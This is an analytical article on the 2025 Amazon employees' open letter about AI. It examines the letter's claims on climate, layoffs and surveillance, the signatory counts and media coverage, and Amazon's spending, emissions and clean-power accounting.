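# The 2025 Amazon employees' open letter on AI: background, response and aftermath

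## What does the letter ask for, who signed it, and how was it reported?

On 26 November 2025, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice (AECJ), a group of Amazon workers that describes itself as independent of the company, published an open letter to chief executive Andy Jassy and the senior leadership team. The group objected to how Amazon was building and using artificial intelligence, and warned of "staggering damage to democracy, to our jobs, and to the earth". At publication, 1,039 employees had signed anonymously, and AECJ printed their job titles.

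Amazon rents out computing power through Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the AI boom had led it to build data centers rapidly. In October 2025, it announced about 14,000 layoffs among its office staff. AECJ started collecting signatures that month, according to HR Grapevine (2025), an HR trade publication.

### The group before the letter

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice (AECJ) dates from late 2018. According to the group's *Who We Are*, Amazon then had no comprehensive climate plan and did not publish its carbon footprint. Members who owned company stock filed a shareholder resolution asking for a plan, and backed it with an open letter to the board and Jeff Bezos, then chief executive. People signed the letter with their full names, which The Hill's *Thousands of Amazon employees urge company to do more on climate change* called "a rare move for tech worker activists". More than 8,700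 eventually signed. The board opposed the resolution and it failed, so the group organized a walkout for 20 September 2019, to coincide with a global climate strike.

The day before the walkout, Bezos announced the Climate Pledge, which committed Amazon to net zero carbon emissions by 2040, meaning it would cut emissions and remove or offset whatever remained. Fortune (2023) confirms the sequence. AECJ claims the pledge as its own victory, and the timing makes that plausible, though nobody can say what Amazon would have done without the pressure. The group is less careful about the walkout's size. On its home page it writes that "thousands" walked out, while its longer history counts 1,700 employees who promised to. CNBC, in a report that NECN carried, put the number at more than 1,500. Los Angeles Times' *Jeff Bezos expanded Amazon’s climate change pledge. His workers want more* (2019) described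 hundreds leaving the Seattle headquarters, and groups in other cities.

Relations got worse in January 2020. *Hundreds of Amazon workers challenge company on climate practices* (Ortutay, 2020) reported that Amazon required employees to ask permission before speaking publicly about the company, and that AECJ said members had received letters threatening them with dismissal for talking to the press. AECJ responded with an online post in which 357 employees defied the policy by criticizing Amazon's climate record under their full names and job titles, according to *More than 350 Amazon employees risk their jobs to speak about climate* (Newcomb, 2020). Amazon told Gizmodo (2020) that it enforced its communications policy and would not let employees "publicly disparage or misrepresent the company".

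Three months later Amazon fired two of the group's leaders, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, both user experience designers who had worked in Seattle for 15 years. After the pandemic began, they had turned the group's attention to warehouse safety. Day (2021) reported in *Amazon violated law in firing employee activists, NLRB says* that they believed an invitation they had just sent for an online event bringing together office and warehouse staff had prompted the firings. Amazon said it fired them for "repeatedly violating internal policies". In April 2021 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects workers who act together over their working conditions, found the firings unlawful and said it would bring a complaint unless Amazon settled.

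On 29 September 2021, at what should have been a hearing on the complaint, an administrative law judge announced a private settlement of the case. In a statement carried in Axios' *Amazon settles with fired tech workers who criticized company* (2021), Amazon welcomed the "mutual agreement" and did not address whether the firings had been illegal. The parties did not release the full terms. Cunningham and Costa said in a statement printed by Carrier Management (2021) that Amazon would have to pay their lost wages. Amazon also had to post a notice to its tech and warehouse workers across the country about their right to act collectively, according to *Fired Amazon Workers Reach Settlement with Amazon*, a release from UFCW 21, the union that had filed the charge for the pair.

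This history was not very reassuring for somebody deciding in 2025 whether to sign. The law had worked, but it took seventeen months, and the two women lost their jobs first. It seems safe to infer that their case influenced the anonymous format, although Amazon Employees for Climate Justice did not mention them in its notes for hesitant signers. "We understand why you're scared because we are too," the organizers wrote. They promised never to pass a name to Amazon, and to withhold even job titles until 1,000 people had signed, which kept the early signers from standing out. In the letter, they complained that Amazon was trying to have the NLRB, the agency that had taken up the 2020 case, declared unconstitutional. Some members later dropped their anonymity to speak at hearings on data centers in Seattle (Fortune, 2026). *Amazon is investigating three employees who spoke out* (Moon, 2026)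 reported that Amazon had opened an investigation into three of them.

### Three charges and three demands

The signers say Amazon is "casting aside its climate goals to build AI". They say its annual emissions have grown roughly 35% since 2019. They cite a plan to spend $150 billion on data centers, and expect many to be built in drought-stricken regions, or in places where the extra demand will keep coal plants running or force utilities to build gas plants. They also accuse Amazon of killing a bill that would have required clean energy for its data centers, and of using AWS to help oil companies drill.

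The signers' argument about jobs starts with Jassy's forecast that AI "agents", programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, would let Amazon employ fewer people. Jassy had promised that the remaining work would be more exciting. The signers instead report higher output targets, shorter deadlines, orders to build AI tools for wasteful purposes, and heavy spending on AI but very little on employees' careers. They say their colleagues in warehouses and delivery vans face work speedups, surveillance, injuries and burnout.

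The charge about surveillance and militarization is the longest and least focused. It covers Amazon's lobbying for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, a $1 billion AWS discount for the Trump administration, and a collaboration with a maker of software for autonomous weapons. The signers write that Amazon "literally does power mass deportation" because it sells cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security and to the data-analysis company Palantir. They object to a revived tool that lets police request footage from owners of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras. They also cite The Washington Post, which Bezos, not Amazon, owns. Because the complaints cover both Amazon's business and its politics, a reader could easily accept some and reject others.

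None of the demands is that Amazon stop developing AI. The signers call for a "responsible rollout", under three headings.

**No AI with dirty energy.** The signatories demand that Amazon carry out a public plan to power every data center with "100% additional, local renewable energy, 24/7", stop making custom AI products that help oil and gas companies extract oil faster, and publish a detailed, science-based path toward its climate commitments.

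**No AI without employee voices.** Working groups of non-managers across the company would get "significant ownership" of three things: each Amazon organization's goals, including how or whether it uses AI; how or whether AI-related layoffs and hiring freezes go ahead; and how to limit side effects such as environmental damage.

**No AI for violence, surveillance, or mass deportation.** The signers want Amazon to take no part in deportations or in the surveillance of Gaza's civilians, and not to work with AI firms whose specialty is drone warfare.

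The qualifiers in the energy demand matter more than the number. "Additional" power comes from plants that would not exist without the buyer. "Local" usually means power from the same grid as the data center, and "24/7" means matching each hour's consumption with clean power generated in that hour. Without those conditions, a company can run a data center on gas at midnight, buy credit for midday solar power from an old plant several states away, and report 100% renewable energy for the year.

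An outside auditor could check most of that first demand. The employee-voice demand would give people with no management role a share of the power to decide whether layoffs happen. It is hard to imagine any large company agreeing to it as written. The surveillance demand is the least developed. It specifies no contract to end, sets no deadline, and leaves open whether selling ordinary cloud storage to an immigration agency would count. Several of the charges have no matching demand, including those about Amazon's lobbying against state AI laws and its legal challenge to the NLRB.

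### The 1,039 employees

The signatories include principal engineers at AWS, a "Level 1 picker", a Whole Foods cashier, a paralegal, an economist, a barista and a shipping worker who gave a job title in German. Many are software engineers, often listed only as "SDE" (software development engineer). Some signatories came from the teams whose work the letter is about. The first title on the list is a senior sustainability specialist, and an energy strategy manager also signed, as did several people from Ring and from Amazon's AGI (artificial general intelligence) division.

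The 1,039 people who signed made up about 0.07% of Amazon's workforce, or about one worker in 1,500. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI* (Paoli, 2025), a Fortune report, compared the signatures with a workforce of about 1.53 million and attributed that figure to Amazon's third-quarter earnings release. The figure was out of date. Amazon reported 1,578,000 employees for the third quarter of 2025, and 1,532,000 for the second quarter of 2024. The signatories' share is about the same with either total.

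Amazon's roughly 350,000 corporate employees, its office staff, are a fairer base for comparison because the letter was signed largely by engineers and managers. If every signer had been a corporate employee, the share would have been about 0.3%. The true share was lower, because the list also includes many pickers, packers and other warehouse workers, and about 30 drivers. About a dozen of the drivers named the contractor that employs them, as in "Driver, Strawhat Logistics". Amazon leaves contractors out of its headcount, but excluding these drivers would not visibly change the percentages.

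Petitions are a poor measure of opinion, and this one is poorer than most. Roughly a thousand people cared enough to give their contact details to a group their employer dislikes while it was cutting jobs. The number of signatures doesn't show how many employees saw the letter, how many agreed but were too frightened to sign, or how many read it and disagreed. The 99.9% who did not sign therefore can't be counted as supporters of Amazon's AI strategy, and the signers can't speak for "Amazon workers" in general. Because each signature covers the whole text, it is also impossible to tell whether someone signed over drought, layoffs or deportations.

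AECJ says it adds signatories only after verifying that they work at Amazon, but it does not explain how, and its promise of confidentiality rules out an independent check. Many of the job titles are detailed enough that the whole list is unlikely to have been invented.

The best available comparison is the group's own 2019 letter, which drew over 6,000 signatures within a week, about a tenth of the corporate workforce at the time, according to Gizmodo's *6,000 Amazon Employees, Including a VP and Directors*. The AI letter took at least most of a month to pass 1,000, even though employees could sign anonymously and the staff was much larger. Support for AECJ may have shrunk, or employees may have been deterred by the new letter's broader and more partisan claims or by the 2020 firings. It is impossible to tell from the signature counts which of these explanations apply.

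Publicity brought relatively few new signatures. By April 2026, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice listed 1,235 employee signatories, 196 more than at launch. The newer signatories included a few directors, a more senior rank, at AWS and in the devices business.

### The supporters outside Amazon

People who did not work at Amazon could sign a separate solidarity statement, and 2,436 had done so at launch. According to Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Let’s Bring AI Hype Back Down To Earth*, these signers said they supported the employees who had signed the letter and found Amazon's "irresponsible AI development and roll out" concerning. They did not have to adopt the letter's three demands.

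The organizers said the signers' employers included Microsoft, Google, Meta, Apple, Boeing, Walmart, Target and Starbucks, and that students at several universities had also signed. The signers included engineers, teachers, nurses, librarians, psychologists and baristas. AECJ gave no breakdown, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 2,436 worked in technology, or how many worked at Microsoft, Google, Meta or Apple. AECJ mentions verifying only the Amazon list.

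This count grew quickly after launch, mostly in the week of the news coverage, and then stopped. Shibu (2025) reported in *Amazon Employees Say Its AI Strategy Threatens Jobs and the Environment* that it had passed 3,600 by 2 December, six days after the letter was published. The Amazon Employees for Climate Justice page showed 4,034 in March and April 2026, and "4,000+" in November 2026.

Several reports wrongly described this mixed group of supporters as employees of big technology companies. Business Today's *Our jobs and the Earth are at risk* (2025) reported support from "more than 2,400 employees at Meta, Google, Apple, and Microsoft", and People Matters reported more than 2,400 workers from the same four companies. HR Grapevine was closer, describing external supporters "from organisations including Google and Apple", and AfroTech correctly called them people outside Amazon. The mistake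 makes the letter look like a movement within the industry that builds AI, which would be much bigger news than a petition that anyone sympathetic could sign.

### The coverage

WIRED broke the story on 26 November, with interviews with four members of the group. The Guardian followed on Friday 28 November. Much of the later coverage rewrote existing reports. HR Grapevine's second-hand report of 27 November featured a senior engineering manager with over two decades at Amazon, who blamed a manufactured "race" in AI for letting executives trample workers. Business Today and People Matters both credited the Guardian. eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms* (2025) called the letter one of the largest collective critiques by employees of Amazon's AI strategy. It quoted the phrase "all-costs justified, warp speed" with the same missing hyphens as Business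 Today, which suggests that the two had a common source other than the letter.

For Fortune, Paoli obtained a statement from an Amazon spokesperson, who denied that the company had abandoned its climate commitments. The article covered the layoffs and Ring as well as emissions, but its summary made the demands sound milder than they are. It described the working groups as "a seat at the table" and left out the words "additional", "local" and "24/7", which make the energy demand hard to meet. LeadDev's *Amazon employees demand a voice in AI decisions amid layoff fears* (2025) led with the working groups and also presented them as a matter of having a voice. Neither article made clear that the signers wanted non-managers to help decide on layoffs.

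The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, also lists the letter in a database that sorts news reports about harm from AI by type. The entry, *Amazon Employees Warn of AI Expansion Risks to Jobs, Climate, and Democracy* (2025), is AI-generated, and the OECD states that such entries do not represent its official views. Because the entry is a machine's summary of press reports, it is not independent recognition of the letter's claims. It repeats the error about the outside signers, describing them as "thousands from other tech firms". It also classifies the letter as a "hazard", meaning a plausible future harm, because the harms "are not described as having already occurred". The signers had in fact described several as already occurring, including rising emissions, work speedups and deportations.

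In the first weeks of coverage, Amazon was the only critic on the record, and nobody seems to have published a substantive challenge to the letter's figures. Paoli noted how small a fraction of the workforce had signed, printed Amazon's denial, and added that the company's emissions had risen 6% in 2024, but quoted no labor economist or energy analyst.

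## Were Amazon's layoffs caused by AI?

The signers based their argument about jobs on a forecast that Jassy emailed to employees on 17 June 2025. According to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2025), Jassy wrote that Amazon would need "fewer people doing some of the jobs" done at the time and more people in other kinds of work, and that the total would fall within a few years. Amazon then cut about 30,000 office jobs by the end of January 2026, and it has denied that AI was the main reason. The denial is fairly convincing if it refers to what AI could do in 2025, but less convincing if it refers to what executives expected AI to do next.

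### The cuts

News of the layoffs leaked before Amazon announced them. On 14 October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Amazon was preparing to cut up to 15% of its human resources staff. On 27 October, Reuters, also citing unnamed sources, put the possible total at 30,000 corporate jobs. Amazon declined to comment to Retail Dive on that number. On 28 October, it announced the 14,000 cuts, 4% of its corporate employees, the Associated Press reported (Chapman, 2025).

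The other half came on 28 January 2026, when Amazon (2026) posted a memo from Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, announcing about 16,000 more job cuts. That brought the total to 30,000, or 8.6% of corporate employees. AECJ members were still using the figure in June, four months after Amazon had reached it. Galetti wrote that many teams had completed their reorganizations in October while others "did not complete that work until now". The January cuts therefore look like the second half of the plan Reuters had described rather than a response to an advance in AI over the winter.

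The 30,000 figure does not include warehouse or shop workers. Amazon also said in January that it would cut about 5,000 retail jobs because it was closing almost all of its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh stores, according to the Daily Herald's *Some companies tie AI to layoffs, but the reality is more complicated*.

Galetti told employees that announcing broad reductions every few months was "not our plan". The rounds since then have been much smaller, but they have kept coming:

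- **July 2026:** Amazon confirmed cuts in its artificial general intelligence division, which builds its large AI models, but gave no number, as Millward reported in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (2026).
- **Early October 2026:** It cut fewer than 1,000 jobs in the United States, India and Britain, mainly in the stores division, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*.
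- **Late October 2026:** It cut about 250 jobs in devices and services.
- **1 December 2026:** It cut fewer than 1,000 more, in books, Kindle, human resources and Amazon Business. Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026) covers this round and the late October one.

Amazon confirmed the October stores cuts and the December cuts, but the figure of "fewer than 1,000" jobs for each comes from Reuters. Some headlines changed this to "nearly 1,000", which implies a total close to that limit. Amazon said only that the December cuts affected a "relatively small number of roles", according to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026). The three rounds with known upper limits add at most about 2,250 jobs to the 30,000.

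### Amazon's explanations

Amazon also posted Galetti's October 2025 memo. In it she tied the cuts to Jassy's campaign to run the company like "the world's largest startup". She called AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and wrote that Amazon needed to be leaner, with fewer layers, to move quickly. Her argument was that AI lets every company innovate faster, so a slow hierarchy would hold Amazon back. This doesn't imply that software would take over the departing employees' work, though it is easy to see why people read the memo that way.

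A spokesperson said at the time that AI was not the reason for the vast majority of the cuts, The Daily Beast reported. On an earnings call on 30 October, Jassy said they were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". He attributed them instead to "culture", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He said years of fast growth had left too many people and too many layers. In remarks quoted more fully by Fortune (2025), he argued that extra layers weaken the "ownership" of employees who do the actual work and should be making the quick decisions.

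When Fortune asked about AI-related job cuts after the open letter, spokesperson Brad Glasser referred it to Galetti's October memo, as Paoli reported. That memo's language about AI had encouraged the suspicion that AI was behind the cuts. Galetti's January memo cited layers, ownership and bureaucracy, and did not mention AI. Amazon was still citing bureaucracy and efficiency in June. By October 2026 Jeff Bezos was blaming excessive hiring during the pandemic, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Amazon Layoffs* (2026).

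These explanations are compatible, since too much hiring produces too many layers, but they don't establish how many of the cuts AI caused. Amazon's phrase "vast majority" implies that AI did cause a minority of them, and the company doesn't seem to have put a number on it. If it were one job in ten, that would be 3,000 people.

### Four meanings of "AI layoffs"

"AI layoffs" can mean at least four things: AI already does the work; managers are cutting jobs because they expect it to; payroll savings are paying for data centers; or AI is a pretext for cuts the company wanted anyway. The letter makes the second claim, based on Jassy's forecast, and also accuses Amazon of favoring AI investment over its workforce. Members of AECJ repeated both complaints in testimony in Seattle in June 2026. Neither the letter nor the testimony depends on AI having already replaced anyone, although demanding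 a say over "AI-related layoffs" implies that such layoffs exist.

If AI already does the work of the people laid off, we would expect the cuts to be concentrated where the tools work best, with output holding up and no rehiring afterwards. The roles cut are mixed evidence for this. The October 2026 round hit customer service, seller support and retail engineering (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*), and Goldman Sachs had named customer service and tech among the fields exposed to AI. But Amazon also cut devices staff and people who build its AI models, and a company can shrink a product team simply because it has lost interest in the product.

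The doubts about AI's role are stronger for the 2025 cuts. Karan Girotra, a management professor at Cornell, told the Daily Herald that most of AI's gains were going to individual employees, who finished their work earlier, and that a company needs time to reorganize before it can use those gains to employ fewer people. Girotra thought Amazon was still cutting back after its pandemic hiring.

That was in early 2026, and the tools have improved quickly. In an October 2026 podcast, Jassy said six engineers had taken 76 days to rebuild the core software that runs models on Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models. The job would once have taken 40 people a year, according to Huxiu's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. The rebuild therefore took about 1.25 engineer-years instead of 40. Jassy picked the example, and a single project is weak evidence about 350,000 jobs,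 but even a fraction of that gain would change how many engineers a team needs. Jassy also predicted that large companies would keep employing fewer people in traditional roles. The "not right now" of October 2025 may have been accurate when it was said but outdated a year later.

**Managers are cutting jobs in anticipation of automation.** Jassy's June email is decent evidence for this, since he approves the budgets and forecast lower headcount. Internal plans linking particular cuts to expected automation would be much better evidence. The closest leaked documents concern warehouses. Fortune (2025) recounted that The New York Times had obtained plans to automate about 75% of operations, which might let Amazon avoid some 600,000 future hires. Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's view. They also concern jobs Amazon might never create, so they can't explain why it dismissed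 office workers. Gallego (2025), a US senator from Arizona, asked the company on 1 December 2025 for written answers about the basis of the layoffs.

Hale (2026) reports in *They come in with an energy and excitement* that Amazon planned to hire 11,000 interns and junior staff in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will soon make beginners unnecessary, though it fits Jassy's forecast of fewer people in some jobs and more in others. Free Press Journal's *Amazon Cuts Nearly 1,000 Jobs In India, US, UK* reports that Amazon was also approaching former employees about technology roles. If many of them returned to their old jobs, it would suggest that managers had cut those jobs before AI tools could do the work.

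State layoff notices offer limited evidence on this question. In a notice filed in Washington State on 2 November 2026, Amazon reported 95 job losses from cuts it had already announced. KIRO 7's account lists the towns and separation dates and says the losses are expected to be permanent. These details help verify the number of job losses, but they don't show why Amazon made the cuts.

At a Seattle hearing in June, AWS engineer Patrick Schloesser cited 30,000 layoffs alongside Amazon's $200 billion in planned capital spending and concluded that big technology companies were "desperate" for computing capacity (Rogelberg, 2026, *Big Tech is desperate*). He did not say that payroll savings were paying for data centers, but many people would take him to mean that.

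Suppose each job cost Amazon $300,000 a year in pay, stock and benefits (this figure does not come from the company).

30,000 jobs × $300,000 = $9 billion a year

$9 billion ÷ $200 billion = 4.5%

If each job cut saved $200,000, the share would be 3%, and at $400,000 it would be 6%. Jassy has since raised the 2026 capital spending figure to $220 billion, and the increase alone is more than twice the assumed savings. Layoffs can't fund construction on this scale, since even dismissing every corporate employee would save $105 billion, about half of the original budget.

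The savings can still make the data center spending look more affordable. Payroll savings raise profit by their full amount in the year they occur, while accountants spread the cost of a data center over its working life. If Amazon spread $200 billion evenly over ten years (another assumption), it would charge $20 billion a year against profit, and $9 billion in savings would offset almost half of that. Verdict similarly argues that Amazon needs healthy finances because it has to keep borrowing to build, and that the layoffs help. Galetti's October memo also listed shifting resources among the aims of the cuts, according to WYSU's *Amazon lays off thousands of corporate workers* (2025). Jassy denied a financial motive, but the savings claim has some merit, if only in this weaker form.

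**AI is a pretext.** N. Lee Plumb, who led "AI enablement" for a team at Amazon until the January cuts, said a company that is simply "bloated" could cut staff, attribute the cuts to AI, and have "a value story" for investors. Ernie Tedeschi, a former White House economist, told Axios that companies are under a lot of pressure to show investors and boards that they are adopting AI.

Jassy could have blamed AI for the cuts when he spoke to investors on 30 October, but he said they were not about AI. The connection came mostly from the press, as in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon will cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in AI push* (2025). Amazon may have benefited from the association without having to defend it, but its repeated denials weaken the argument that it used AI as a pretext.

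The "bloated" half of Plumb's account has better support. Axios reported that Amazon cut 10,000 corporate jobs in 2022, before generative AI could plausibly have replaced many office workers, and that total headcount had grown from about 650,000 at the start of 2019 to around 1.6 million. Most of that growth was in blue-collar jobs, though, so it doesn't show how overstaffed the offices were. Pandemic hiring also becomes a less persuasive explanation with each new round of layoffs, since by December 2026 Amazon had been correcting for it for four years.

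Overstaffing probably explains more of the 30,000 layoffs than AI does, though expectations about AI likely made executives more willing to cut deeply. Confirming this would require seeing Amazon's internal headcount plans.

### Pressure on the employees who stayed

The signers' complaints about daily work are easier to check in principle, because thousands of people work with the same targets and tools. The best evidence is of pressure to use AI. In his June 2025 email, Jassy told employees to "use and experiment with AI whenever you can" and to learn to do more with "scrappier teams". Plumb said that managers received reports on people who weren't using the company's AI tools, and then "they would talk to you about using it".

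Plumb's account is useful because he had no obvious reason to help AECJ. He liked the AI tools and was running for Congress as a Republican on a platform against work visas. He claimed that only five people at Amazon used its coding assistant, Kiro, more heavily or had achieved more with it. Amazon still laid him off, so his heavy use of AI did not protect his job.

The complaints about higher output targets and shorter deadlines have less support. They rest mainly on the signers' own accounts, without published targets or schedules from before and after to compare, but they are plausible. If 320,000 people had to do the work of 350,000, each would have about 9% more to do, unless Amazon dropped some of the work or AI did it. Raising targets is also an obvious way for an employer to claim the time that, according to Girotra, employees were saving for themselves.

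The least supported charge is that managers order teams to build "wasteful" AI tools for projects that don't need them. An internal list of such projects, with their costs and how often anyone used them, would do much to settle it.

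## How did Amazon answer, and do its spending and energy record support the answer?

Amazon's reply dealt almost entirely with the climate charge. Spokesperson Brad Glasser told Fortune that the claim it had abandoned its climate commitments was "categorically false and ignores the facts". Paoli reported that Glasser cited as evidence "two advanced nuclear energy agreements", investments in more than 600 renewable energy projects, and work to make data centers and other operations more efficient. On job cuts, Glasser pointed to the October layoff memo.

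Glasser did not dispute the signers' figures for emissions or spending. The statement Fortune printed also does not mention AI tools for oil companies, the clean-energy bill that Amazon allegedly killed, the employee working groups, Ring, deportations, drones or the conditions attached to the energy demand. Amazon was not obliged to answer every point, and Fortune may have shortened the statement, but the printed version does not indicate whether Amazon would accept any of the demands.

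Amazon's sustainability report for 2025, published on 1 July 2026, provides some of the missing information. Amazon says its data centers are seven times more water-efficient than the industry average, and that it is 75% of the way to returning more water to communities than those data centers use. These figures are company-wide, so they don't settle the complaint about building in drought-stricken regions. The signers also wanted a detailed plan for meeting the net-zero pledge. The report's list of goals includes 100,000 electric vans by 2030 and net zero by 2040, but no interim target for total emissions.

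### The spending

The letter's figure of $150 billion for data centers was out of date and far too low. It matches a March 2024 Bloomberg report, which Paoli cites, about Amazon's plans for the following 15 years, or about $10 billion a year. The signers left out the 15-year period, so a reader could easily mistake the total for a near-term budget, but Amazon was already spending so much that this reading would not overstate its spending.

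| Period | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Each year from 2024 | about $10 billion | Bloomberg's total divided by 15, data centers only |
| January to September 2025 | $89.9 billion | Actual capital expenditure |
| All of 2025 | about $125 billion | Amazon's forecast in October 2025 |
| All of 2026 | about $200 billion | Amazon's first forecast, repeated in April |
| All of 2026 | about $220 billion | Amazon's forecast after its second-quarter results |

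The 2025 figures come from CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025), which reports $34.2 billion for the third quarter alone. Amazon gave the $200 billion forecast with its results for the end of 2025, and *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) reports the increase to $220 billion. At that rate, Amazon would spend $150 billion in a little over eight months.

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others because capital expenditure also pays for warehouses and vehicles. Jassy described the $200 billion as spending "across Amazon" and mentioned robotics and satellites as well as AI and chips. Most of the 2026 money is going to data center infrastructure, according to a Financial Times report in Arabic translation, *موظفو «أمازون» يواجهون سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي* (روزنر-أودين, 2026). If "most" means at least half, that is at least $110 billion in one year, eleven times the yearly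 rate behind the letter's number.

In the month the letter appeared, Amazon also announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers of AWS, starting in 2026. Paoli gives no end date for this plan, so the spending can't be divided by year, and some or all of it may already be included in the totals above. The plan matters more for the surveillance charge than for the climate one, because the signers objected to Amazon's work for the Trump administration and Amazon was preparing to do a lot more government computing.

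None of this shows that Amazon abandoned its climate goals, since the totals don't indicate what will power the buildings. Amazon's emissions record is a better test.

### The emissions

The signers wrote that Amazon's annual emissions had grown "roughly 35%" since 2019. The latest figures they could have used were for 2024, when Amazon emitted 68.25 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon’s Emissions Climbed 6% in 2024 on Data Center Buildout* (2025). This unit converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. The 2024 total was a third more than in 2019. Amazon has since revised it to 69.55 million tons, which makes the growth about 36%, so the letter's number is fair under either figure.

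Amazon's carbon emissions rose 6% in 2024, the first increase since 2021. Halverson (2025), in *Amazon’s carbon emissions jump as AI push tests company’s climate pledge*, attributed the rise mostly to the delivery fleet and data center construction. Amazon reported emissions of 80.85 million tons for 2025, up 16%, which is the increase campaigners cite. Transport Topics' *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025* (2026) puts the growth since 2019 at 58%.

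By Amazon's accounting, electricity for data centers caused only a small part of the 2025 rise in its emissions. Emissions from purchased electricity rose 34% but made up only 5% of the total. Supply-chain emissions made up 76% and grew 20%, which accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the increase. That category includes the steel and concrete in new data centers, but also fuel burned by delivery contractors and the manufacture of Amazon's own products, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI.

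Amazon prefers to measure emissions per dollar of revenue. These fell 38% between 2019 and 2025 while revenue grew 156%, and Amazon concludes in its sustainability report that it is "decoupling growth from emissions". That is a reasonable description of the six years if it means only that emissions grew more slowly than sales. In 2025, however, emissions rose 16% and revenue rose 12%. Emissions per dollar therefore went up for the first time since 2019, as GeekWire noted in *The cost of the AI boom* (2026).

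Amazon says that when it made the pledge, it expected emissions to rise before falling in the longer term. In *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says* (McDonnell, 2026), Kara Hurst, its chief sustainability officer, said the company was still "absolutely gunning towards" 2040, but that the rise would go on for years. To get from the 2025 level to zero by 2040 in a straight line, Amazon would have to cut its emissions by 5.4 million tons every year. It can offset whatever remains in 2040, but each further year of growth makes the later cuts steeper.

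Glasser was right that Amazon has kept the pledge, so the signers' phrase "casting aside its climate goals" goes too far if it means that Amazon has given them up. But the phrase could also mean that Amazon builds first and lets emissions rise, and the 2025 figures support that reading better than any evidence the signers had when they wrote.

### The renewable projects and the nuclear deals

The "more than 600" projects had become 712 by January 2026, with 42 gigawatts (GW) of capacity once all of them are running. Solar panels on the roofs of warehouses and shops inflate the count, making up 337 of the projects but only 42 megawatts (MW), a thousandth of the total capacity. Nearly all the capacity is in the other 375 projects: 264 solar farms, 109 wind farms and two nuclear projects. The total is still a very large amount of clean power, and Amazon says no other corporation has a larger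 portfolio.

Glasser did not name the "two advanced nuclear energy agreements". The sustainability report describes these nuclear commitments:

- **X-energy and Energy Northwest.** Amazon has invested in X-energy, a developer of small modular reactors, with the aim of bringing 5 GW of new nuclear power to the US grid by 2039. The first project is the Cascade Advanced Energy Facility in Washington State, which Amazon is helping to build with X-energy and the utility Energy Northwest. The report gives no date for Cascade's first power.
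- **Talen Energy.** Amazon has expanded its contract with Talen, which owns most of the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, to 1,900 MW through 2042, with options to extend. Susquehanna has been running since the 1980s.

Cascade is almost certainly one of Glasser's two. The other is harder to identify. Talen would fit the report's count of two nuclear projects, but in the report "advanced" refers to small modular reactors, and Susquehanna is a conventional plant. Amazon's 2024 agreement with the utility Dominion Energy to explore building a small reactor in Virginia would fit that word better.

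The choice matters because the deals affect the climate differently. Cascade would add new carbon-free power, but it supplied none to the data centers Amazon was opening in 2025. Talen's Susquehanna plant already produces power, so if Amazon buys it, other customers on the grid may have to get theirs elsewhere. Amazon argues that long contracts keep nuclear plants from closing when power prices fall. That argument has some force, since saving a plant from closure is nearly as good as building a new one, but applying it here would require evidence that Susquehanna was at risk of closing.

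The last item in Glasser's statement is efficiency, where Amazon does well but has limited room to improve. For each unit of electricity that reaches the computers, its data centers use another 0.14 units for cooling, lighting and other overhead, compared with a public cloud average of 0.25. Eliminating that overhead would cut their electricity use by about 12%. Better chips can save more, but Amazon says it also added more data center capacity in 2025 than any other company, including over 1.2 GW in the last quarter.

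### How both sides can be right about clean power

Amazon says it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy in 2025, for the third year running. The signers also ask for 100% renewable energy, but they want it to come from new, local sources in every hour.

A data center that draws a steady 10 MW uses 240 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. Suppose its owner buys that much each day from a solar farm, which produces all of it in ten daylight hours.

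Annual matching: 240 MWh bought ÷ 240 MWh used = 100%

Hourly matching: 10 MW × 10 hours = 100 MWh used while the sun shines; 100 ÷ 240 = about 42%

The other 140 MWh of solar power goes to other customers during the day, and the data center takes 140 MWh from the grid at night, some of it probably from gas or coal. To reach 100% hour by hour, the owner would need a battery that could hold slightly more than 140 MWh, to allow for losses, or wind, hydro or nuclear power for the other 14 hours. At the end of 2025, Amazon had 15 solar projects paired with batteries.

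The surplus solar power can still replace fossil power for other customers. A solar farm on a grid full of coal plants may even prevent more emissions than one next to a data center where the grid is already fairly clean. Amazon co-founded the Emissions First Partnership, a coalition that lobbies to rewrite the carbon accounting rules for electricity. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice accuses Amazon of pressing the standards bodies for weaker rules, according to GeekWire. The case for Amazon's approach is strongest for new renewable plants that would not have been built without it, and weakest as support for the company's claim that its data centers run on clean power.

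Amazon's reported emissions also depend heavily on the method used to count electricity. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, which gives a lower level of assurance than a full audit, lists 3.74 million tons for purchased electricity in 2025. This "market-based" figure takes account of the clean power a company has contracted for. A footnote gives a "location-based" figure of 21.82 million tons, almost six times as much, based on the average emissions of the grids where Amazon consumes the electricity. Using that figure would raise Amazon's 2025 total from 81 million tons to about 99 million, and electricity's share from 5% to 22%.

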